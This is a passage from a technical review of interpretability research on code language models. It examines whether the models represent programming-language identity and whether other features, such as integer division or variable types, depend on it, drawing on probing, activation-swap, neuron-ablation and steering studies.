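Gorgone and Carcassi gave every variable a name that suggested the wrong data type, such as a string-like name for an integer, and tested how well probes could still read the true type. They scored each probe by its accuracy minus that of a similar probe trained on random labels. For a CodeLlama probe trained on Java, the score fell from 87 to 74 on other Java programs and from 73 to 39 on Python programs without type annotations. Part of the type representation that the two languages appeared to share therefore depended on variable names.

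*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* also replaced the names in each program with random strings and compared the program's activations before and after. The two versions were most similar in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so names seem to matter less there. But the high similarity is hard to interpret because the study used uncentred cosines, and even random pairs of programs have average cosines between 0.74 and 0.98 in the three models from the contest-solution study. The comparison also covers the whole activation. To learn about language identity, one would project both versions onto the language subspace and compare their positions there.

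Reformatting works best as a test in a language that allows very different layouts. Haskell programmers can mark blocks with either indentation or braces and semicolons without changing what the program means. If adding braces moved a Haskell program's representation towards Java in the early language subspace, the subspace would encode punctuation, but if the representation stayed where it was, the subspace would have to encode something more general. Java and C# allow the opposite test because they are different languages that look alike.

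Masking keywords is harder to interpret because the resulting program is unlike anything in the training data. A probe might fail because the activations are unusual, even if the model didn't rely on those keywords to identify the language. Leaving the program intact would be safer, either excluding keywords and punctuation from the average or using only the activation at a token that both languages share, such as the `h` in `return w * h`. This removes the direct contribution of a brace's own embedding, but not the information that attention has copied from the brace to the `h`, so a successful probe might still be detecting nearby braces.

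Conflicting cues would separate those two possibilities. Wilam's misplaced keywords suggest a test in which a Python program contains several lines of Java inside a string, followed by ordinary Python. After the string, a detector for nearby braces and semicolons should shift towards Java, whereas a representation of the program's language should still indicate Python. A control version should use an equally long string of plain English, to confirm that the Java causes any shift. If early layers shifted towards Java and later ones did not, the first layer that still indicated Python would be a better estimate of where the model identifies the language than any layer at which a probe merely succeeds.

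## Whether the language subspace changes how other features of code behave

A code model could represent a program as Java even when the program contains misleading strings and odd formatting, yet never use that information. Whether other features depend on this representation still needs to be tested.

The earlier division example is a convenient test case. A feature for whole numbers should be more active at the `2` of `7 / 2` in Java, where the result is 3, than in Python, where it is 3.5. The test has to show whether this difference comes through the language subspace or directly from nearby keywords.

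### Swapping only the language component

The test starts with one program in both languages. At an early layer, researchers record the activation of every token in each version. They then run the Python version again, but replace the part of each activation inside the language subspace with the part from the matching Java token:

```
h_swap = h_Python + U Uᵀ (h_Java − h_Python)
```

The columns of *U* are again the directions of the subspace. If h_Python is (−2, 5, 1), h_Java is (4, 5, 3) and the subspace is the first axis, then h_swap is (4, 5, 1). The text is still Python, and only the first coordinate comes from Java.

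The later layers then run as usual. If *a* is the feature's activation at the `2` in one of those layers, the share of the language difference that the swap reproduces is

```
share = (a_swap − a_Python) / (a_Java − a_Python)
```

Suppose the subspace has ten dimensions and the test gives the results below. All the numbers are invented. The last column is for `7.0 / 2`, which gives 3.5 in both languages.

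| Part taken from the Java run | Feature at `7 / 2` | Share | Feature at `7.0 / 2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Language subspace | 8.0 | 75% | 2.1 |
| Everything outside it | 4.4 | 30% | 2.0 |
| Random subspace, ten dimensions | 2.1 | 1% | 2.0 |
| Pooled PCA, ten dimensions | 3.6 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Everything | 10.0 | 100% | 2.0 |

These results would be strong evidence for mediation, since the language subspace accounts for most of the difference and ten random directions account for almost none of it. But the random control is weak, as in the removal experiments. Scaling the random edit up to the length of the language edit would make the comparison fairer, though pooled PCA is again the more demanding control.

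Swapping everything outside the subspace tests whether the feature also gets information from there. This swap reproduces 30% of the difference, so the feature does get some, perhaps from the keywords. The two shares can add up to more than 100%, here 105%, because the feature need not respond linearly to the edit.

Swapping the subspace component in only one direction can be misleading if the feature is nonlinear. Suppose the feature is active only when both the subspace and the rest of the activation indicate Java. Putting the Java component into a Python run then reproduces 0% of the difference in the feature's activation between the two runs, while putting the Python component into a Java run removes all of it. If either source is enough to activate the feature, the first swap reproduces all of the difference and the second removes none. The test should therefore run in both directions.

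### Changing a feature's response

The `7.0 / 2` column matters because a feature can depend on language in two ways. It might rise by the same amount on every line of Java, as a feature for "a semicolon comes soon" might. Or it might respond differently to the same expression, as a whole-number feature should. Only the second is an interaction, which means that the effect of language depends on something else in the input. In the example, its size is

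```
(10 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 8
```

The first bracket is the difference between Java and Python for `7 / 2`, and the second is the difference between them for `7.0 / 2`. The claim that other features adapt to the language requires an interaction, although mediation in general does not, since a constant shift can also pass through the language subspace.

This column also helps show whether the language subspace mistakenly includes information about whole numbers. Java programs declare many variables as `int`, so some of this information may enter the subspace through the average Java activation. The swap would then directly supply the information the feature responds to, and the feature's activation should rise for `7.0 / 2` as well. Estimating the subspace from programs that only handle text would reduce the problem.

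Another safeguard is to use the average difference between Java and Python instead of the activations of the translated program:

```
h_edit = h_Python + U Uᵀ (m_Java − m_Python)
```

If the means come from other programs, this edit can't add information specific to the program under test. It may also be too crude, because a bracket, a variable name and a number may need different shifts.

### Which tokens correspond

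The swap needs pairs of corresponding tokens, but translated programs rarely align token for token. For example, `print(7 / 2)` in Python becomes `System.out.println(7 / 2);` in Java. The `7`, `/` and `2` match, but `System` has no counterpart in the Python version. The closing brackets may not match either, because a tokenizer can keep `)` separate in Python and merge `);` into one token in Java.

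Swapping only the matching tokens leaves the others in their original language. Attention in a later layer could then bring Python information from `print` to the edited `2`, and the swap would appear to fail. Adding the average difference to every token doesn't require matching pairs, but it is the crude shift just described.

A cleaner option is to use prompts that differ only in the name of the language. "In Java, 7 / 2 equals" and "In Python, 7 / 2 equals" line up token for token if the tokenizer gives each name one token. Any difference in the model's activations at the `2` must then come from the name. But here the model reads the language from a word, not from syntax, and it may represent the two kinds of evidence differently. Running the test on both kinds of prompt would show whether the same subspace matters for both.

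None of the studies discussed here runs the full test, in either natural or programming languages. The closest precedent comes from German.

### A neuron that later neurons depend on

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. The neuron is active on German text, and a classifier that used only its activation separated German from English with an F1 score of 0.97.

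To find out whether the model used the neuron, the researchers fixed it at its average value on English text. This raised the model's prediction loss on German by more than 10%. They then divided the effect in two, following a distinction by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. For the direct effect, they changed the neuron but held every later layer's output at its original value. The neuron could then affect the prediction only by its own contribution to the residual stream.
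2. For the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone but gave the later layers the outputs they would have produced without its German signal.

The German neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. It directly raises the probability of common German tokens. Its indirect effect is through neurons in later layers that recognise and continue particular German sequences, which are active only if the German neuron is active too.

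The language hypothesis requires this kind of interaction, in which neither the sequence nor the German signal is enough by itself. For 189 three-token sequences, fixing the neuron at its English value eventually more than doubled the loss, mostly through its effect on later layers. Quirke and colleagues chose sequences that depended strongly on the neuron, so the figure does not describe German sequences in general.

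They also tested each sequence after 20 random common German tokens. The model still identified the context as German, although the words didn't form a sentence. Vocabulary alone therefore seems enough to activate the neuron, so the question of surface features remains open here too.

Relying on probes is risky because a German signal can be readable long before much else in the model depends on it. At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most of them had no noticeable effect on predictions when the researchers fixed their values, and many soon stopped responding specifically to German. Neuron 669 had an F1 score of 0.9 by the 13th checkpoint, but removing it at the 20th raised the loss by only 0.4%. By the 100th, removing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

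It is unclear why this dependence developed. The model could already predict the German sequences without the neuron, and its loss on them improved little afterwards. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the dependence stops sequence detectors from responding by mistake in other languages. That would be useful if a model stores many sequences in overlapping directions.

The experiment differs from the proposed test in three ways. It edits one neuron, which writes along a single direction that may not lie in a subspace PCA would find. The neuron is in the middle of the network rather than in the first layers. The edit also removes the German signal from German text. Setting the neuron to its German value in English text would show whether the signal is enough to activate the later neurons when their sequence appears.

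### Where code models find a variable's type

A feature that works the same way in every language may still depend on language to get its input. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo looked for attention heads that connect a variable to its type, meaning heads in which the variable's name always attends most to the token giving its type, such as `int`. An attention head is one of several units in a layer's attention part, and each head has its own pattern of which tokens receive information from which others.

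They found heads that did this in Python, Java and Go in all three models they tested, LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. The same head has to attend to different positions in different languages, because Java puts the type before the name, as in `int x`, while Python puts it after, as in `x: int`. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so in Python the head can attend to the type only from a later mention of `x`.

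North and colleagues then trained probes to read the type from the residual stream at the variable's name. Probes trained on one language and tested on another were 72% to 100% accurate. The languages therefore largely share a representation of the type at that point, at least for these simple programs.

The researchers next set the output of all the type-moving heads to zero and retested the probes. Before this edit, every probe was fully accurate on its own language. The table gives their accuracy afterwards.

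| Model | Python probe on Python | Java probe on Java | Go probe on Go | Probes on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 55 | 85 | 40 | 20–75 |
| GPT-J 6B | 30 | 95 | 85 | 25–60 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44 | 98 | 91 | 28–56 |

Transfer between languages fell sharply in every model, but probes for Java still did well on Java, and in two models probes for Go still did well on Go. North and colleagues suggest that these probes could rely on syntax specific to their language. If so, the activations carry two kinds of information about type, one shared across the languages and one tied to a particular language.

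But these probes are frozen, so some of the collapse may come from unusual activations rather than missing information. Turning off the same number of other heads would help tell these two causes apart. The high scores for Java are harder to dismiss, because a probe that still works after the edit must be using information that the edit left intact.

The paper also raises the possibility that models translate other languages into a Python-like form, since the edit damaged the Python probes most in two models. It calls for more investigation before anyone relies on this idea. In LLaMA 2, the Go probe did even worse than the Python probe, which is a good reason for caution.

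How the head finds the type in each language matters for the language hypothesis. Earlier layers might mark the type token in the same way whatever the syntax, so that the head doesn't need information about the language. Or the head might use a language direction to select which token to attend to. Swapping the early language component would distinguish the two. If the head attends to the wrong token after the swap, it depends on language identity. If it still attends to the type, it probably relies on local syntax or on a mark from earlier layers.

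### Constructs with partly separate neurons

Other features overlap less. Wilam compared neurons in Python and Rust for seven kinds of construct, such as loops and function definitions. The study kept only the neurons that were active for a construct but not for its misplaced keyword, then divided the number common to both languages by the size of the smaller of the two languages' sets. The table gives this share as a percentage, averaged over layers.

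| Construct | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5 | 34.0 |
| Branching | 51.7 | 27.1 |
| Return | 50.3 | 17.7 |
| Type definition | 43.4 | 14.6 |
| Loop control | 33.0 | 28.9 |
| Module import | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| Function definition | 14.9 | 3.8 |

Wilam counts a construct as shared if the overlap is above 10%, and every pair passes except function definition in Qwen2.5-Coder. This threshold is hard to interpret because it doesn't depend on the sizes of the sets. If the larger set covers a fifth of the neurons in a layer, a random set will share about a fifth of its members with it, so an overlap of 17.7% could be due to chance. Larger sets in DeepSeek-Coder could also explain the difference between the models. Comparing each pair with random sets of the same sizes would show how much of the overlap to expect by chance.

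The low figure for function definitions fits the difference in syntax, since Python's `def` introduces an indented block and Rust's `fn` a block in braces. But separate neurons don't imply that a language subspace selects between them, because the token `def` could activate one set directly and `fn` the other. Loops would test this better, because both languages use `for`. If the model uses different neurons for the same keyword, something else in the program must determine which ones.

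Wilam also switched off neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder while it read Python. For four constructs (`import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`), this lowered the probability of the correct continuation more for the real construct than for the misplaced keyword, and the gap was larger than with random neurons. For `break`, the gap was larger with random neurons. The experiment covered only Python, so it doesn't show whether the neurons common to both languages do the same job in Rust.

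### Editing function and language separately

Christensen and colleagues, whose variance measurements showed language giving way to function in the middle layers, ran the most ambitious edits of this kind in code models. They treat the model's state for a programming task as a sum:

```
Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)
```

Here *f* is the function to compute, λ is the programming language, and *s* is the strategy, either iteration or recursion. Z₀ is the part common to all tasks. Under this equation, "add up the digits" makes the same contribution whether the answer should be in Java or Haskell.

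Suppose the state consists of two numbers. Summing contributes (1, 0), multiplying contributes (3, 0), and Java contributes (0, 5). The state for "sum in Java" is then (1, 5). The difference between multiplying and summing is (2, 0) in any language, so adding the difference measured in Haskell to the "sum in Java" state gives (3, 5), the state for "multiply in Java".

The real states are larger. In each layer, attention computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is what they receive from it. Software caches these vectors so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Christensen and colleagues edited the cached keys and values.

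Each prompt began with a task description and ended with the same formatting instruction, or suffix. The researchers padded the descriptions so that the suffix always occupied the same positions. This solves the matching problem because the suffix tokens are identical in every prompt, and their representations differ only in the information that attention has moved into them. After the model had read the prompt, the researchers blocked its attention to the parts of the description that named what they were changing, so it had to get that information from the suffix.

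To estimate the change from summing to multiplying, they averaged over languages other than the one under test:

```
Δ(sum → product) = average of [Z(product, λ) − Z(sum, λ)]
```

If this edit works in Java, it can't be because the edit contains a Java answer. They used the edits in three ways:

| Test | Starting prompt | Edit | Desired program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Sum, in Java | Change sum to product | Product, in Java |
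| Installation | No function named, in Java | Add product | Product, in Java |
| Composition | Neither named | Add product and add Java | Product, in Java |

A program counted as a success if it passed six tests of its output and was in the right language.

### How well the edits worked

The main experiments covered Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV7-13.3B, a recurrent network without ordinary attention. According to the paper's plots, edits estimated from other languages usually worked nearly as well as those estimated in the same language. Combining a function edit with a language edit also worked well, even though neither the function nor the language was in the prompt. Adding a strategy as a third edit was much harder. The edits failed in Pythia-6.9B, which again served as the control.

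The evidence comes from only four functions, which computed the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares and the number of even digits. The researchers tested these in nine languages, leaving out Python because models choose it by default. That makes 36 trials per condition, or 72 when strategy was involved. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate over 36 independent trials has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. These trials are also far from independent, since all four functions go through the digits of a number, and a successful edit may change only one operation inside an otherwise similar loop.

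The results look more general than they are because the models and functions were selected. The researchers tested 26 models on 310 problems and chose the three transformers that best kept working when they could no longer attend to the description. They also chose functions that these models could still write under that condition. The same edits largely failed on Mistral-Small-3.2. Blocking attention to the description made them somewhat more effective, but the model then wrote much worse code. Mistral may keep the relevant information at other tokens.

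In a larger follow-up, Christensen and colleagues estimated modifiers such as "double the result" or "square each digit first", then applied them to functions, languages and wordings not found in the examples used to estimate them. They ran 160 trials on each model.

| Model | Correct programs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV7-13.3B | 111 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 | 44% |
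| Gemma-4-31B | 48 | 30% |

The main experiments used the same wording for each function, and success fell when the researchers varied it. Random edits and edits for the wrong modifier never produced the right program. In RWKV7, 48 of the 49 failures visibly contained the intended change but applied it incorrectly. These results are weaker than those in the main plots, but they may be better evidence that the edits transfer, because the new wording rules out a near copy of the original prompt.

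### Where the sum breaks down

The additive equation is only approximate. When the researchers put a Haskell state for iteration into a Java prompt, Gemma-4-31B wrote Java with a stream and a reduction, a style closer to Haskell than the plain loop it wrote when they asked for iteration in words. The state for iteration therefore also contained something from Haskell.

Christensen and colleagues add a correction for this:

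```
Z_S(s, λ) ≈ Z_S(s) + δZ_S(s, λ)
```

The correction δZ_S is an interaction, since it depends on strategy and language together. Such an interaction is plausible because the natural way to iterate depends on what the language offers. The correction is the study's clearest sign that the representation of another feature varies with the programming language. But the experiment does not show that a language subspace causes the variation. The model could learn a separate state for iteration in Haskell without computing it from a general state for Haskell.

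Averaging can also remove part of a function. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a program in one language and moved the resulting suffix state into a prompt for a different language. One invented function, kanex, adds one to each digit before summing them, so 352 gives 13 instead of 10. In Gemma-4-31B, the state from a single example produced a correct program in 42 of 50 cases. The average state over examples in several languages never produced a correct program, and gave the ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages.

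Averaging would have kept the extra step if it had the same direction in every language. One explanation is that its direction varies between languages, which would again be an interaction. Another is that the effect of the state is highly nonlinear, so the average of several working states may not work.

### A toy model with no interaction

To study how separate states for function and language could arise, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences. Each sequence had one of three "functions", which determined the pattern of symbols, and one of eight "languages", which determined how the symbols were written. In one function, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. A symbol appeared as a token shared by all languages 80% of the time and as one specific to the sequence's language the other 20%.

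One group of models could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while another could attend to the whole sequence. Both predicted the next token almost as well as possible, with a loss about 0.0008 nats above the optimum. But editing the suffix to add a function and a language to a neutral prompt succeeded 99% of the time in the first group and 9% in the second.

The difference comes from where the models keep information. A model with a short attention window must copy the function and language forward before they leave the window, while a model that can always attend to earlier text doesn't need to. In models of the second kind, even a prompt that named the right function and language worked only 8% of the time once the researchers hid it. This shows that little usable information was at the suffix, but these models may still have had a reusable state elsewhere.

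The toy model can't be used to test whether features adapt to a language, because its languages change only how a symbol looks, not what a function does with it. Programming languages differ in both respects. For example, `7 / 2` evaluates to 3 in Java and 3.5 in Python 3.

### What additivity leaves open

The additive equation predicts independence. If a feature is a linear readout *w* of the state, its difference between Java and Python is

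```
w·Z_L(Java) − w·Z_L(Python)
```

The difference between the two languages doesn't depend on the function *f*. Such a feature can be higher in Java than in Python, but only by the same amount for every function, so it can't respond to division differently in the two languages.

Even when language and other features of code add together in the model's state, a nonlinear feature can still make their effects interact. For example, if integer division and Java each add 3 to a neuron's input, and the neuron outputs only the amount above 4, it outputs 0 when either is present alone and 2 when both are.

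| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| `7 / 2` | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 3 + 0 − 4, so 0 |
| `7.0 / 2` | 0 + 3 − 4, so 0 | 0 + 0 − 4, so 0 |

The neuron is active only for division of whole numbers in Java, although its input is a simple sum. Additivity is therefore compatible with mediation, and even makes it easier, because one language direction can serve many features. But additivity is not evidence that any such neuron exists.

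The same function edit produces different code in Java and Haskell, which suggests that later computation combines function and language. But the output is too coarse to identify which features are involved. Once the model has written a few tokens of Java, it can also identify the language from those tokens, and the rest of the program could follow from them.

The edits also differ from the proposed test because they change keys and values at the end of a prompt rather than a few principal components of the early residual stream. The prompt names the language in words, so the experiment doesn't test how the model recognises Java from code. One could get closer to the proposed test by keeping only the part of the language edit that lies in an early language subspace and comparing its success rate with that of the full edit.

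### Steering the choice of language and library

A simpler edit can also change which programming language a model writes. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) averaged activations over the last few tokens of prompts for each of two options, such as Python and C++. As in the natural-language steering experiments, they added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations, in this case at every token in one layer.

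The study tested CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used 162 programming problems for Python and C++, and 100 prompts per condition for each of four pairs of libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. It used half the prompts to choose the best layer and the other half to measure the effect.

Without an edit, models given a neutral prompt usually wrote Python and rarely C++. The edit shifted all three models towards the chosen language or library, most strongly in CodeGemma. It often worked even when the prompt asked for the other one, though less reliably for rare options such as the library CuPy. In a test on two plotting libraries, strong edits led to repetitive or incomplete programs.

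These results show that later layers respond to a single direction, but that direction may have little to do with identifying the language of existing code. The C++ vector could instead encode an intention to write C++. The library results make this more plausible, because the same method can steer between NumPy and CuPy, which are both Python libraries. The paper doesn't report which layers worked best, so its results don't help determine whether early layers matter.

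Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each output matched the target, and did not fully assess whether the code was correct. A program can look like C++ and still treat `7 / 2` as 3.5. A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to add their vector while the model reads the division example in a fixed Python program, and measure the whole-number feature before the model writes anything. If the feature shifted for `7 / 2` but not for `7.0 / 2`, newly written C++ tokens could not be the cause, because the text would not have changed.
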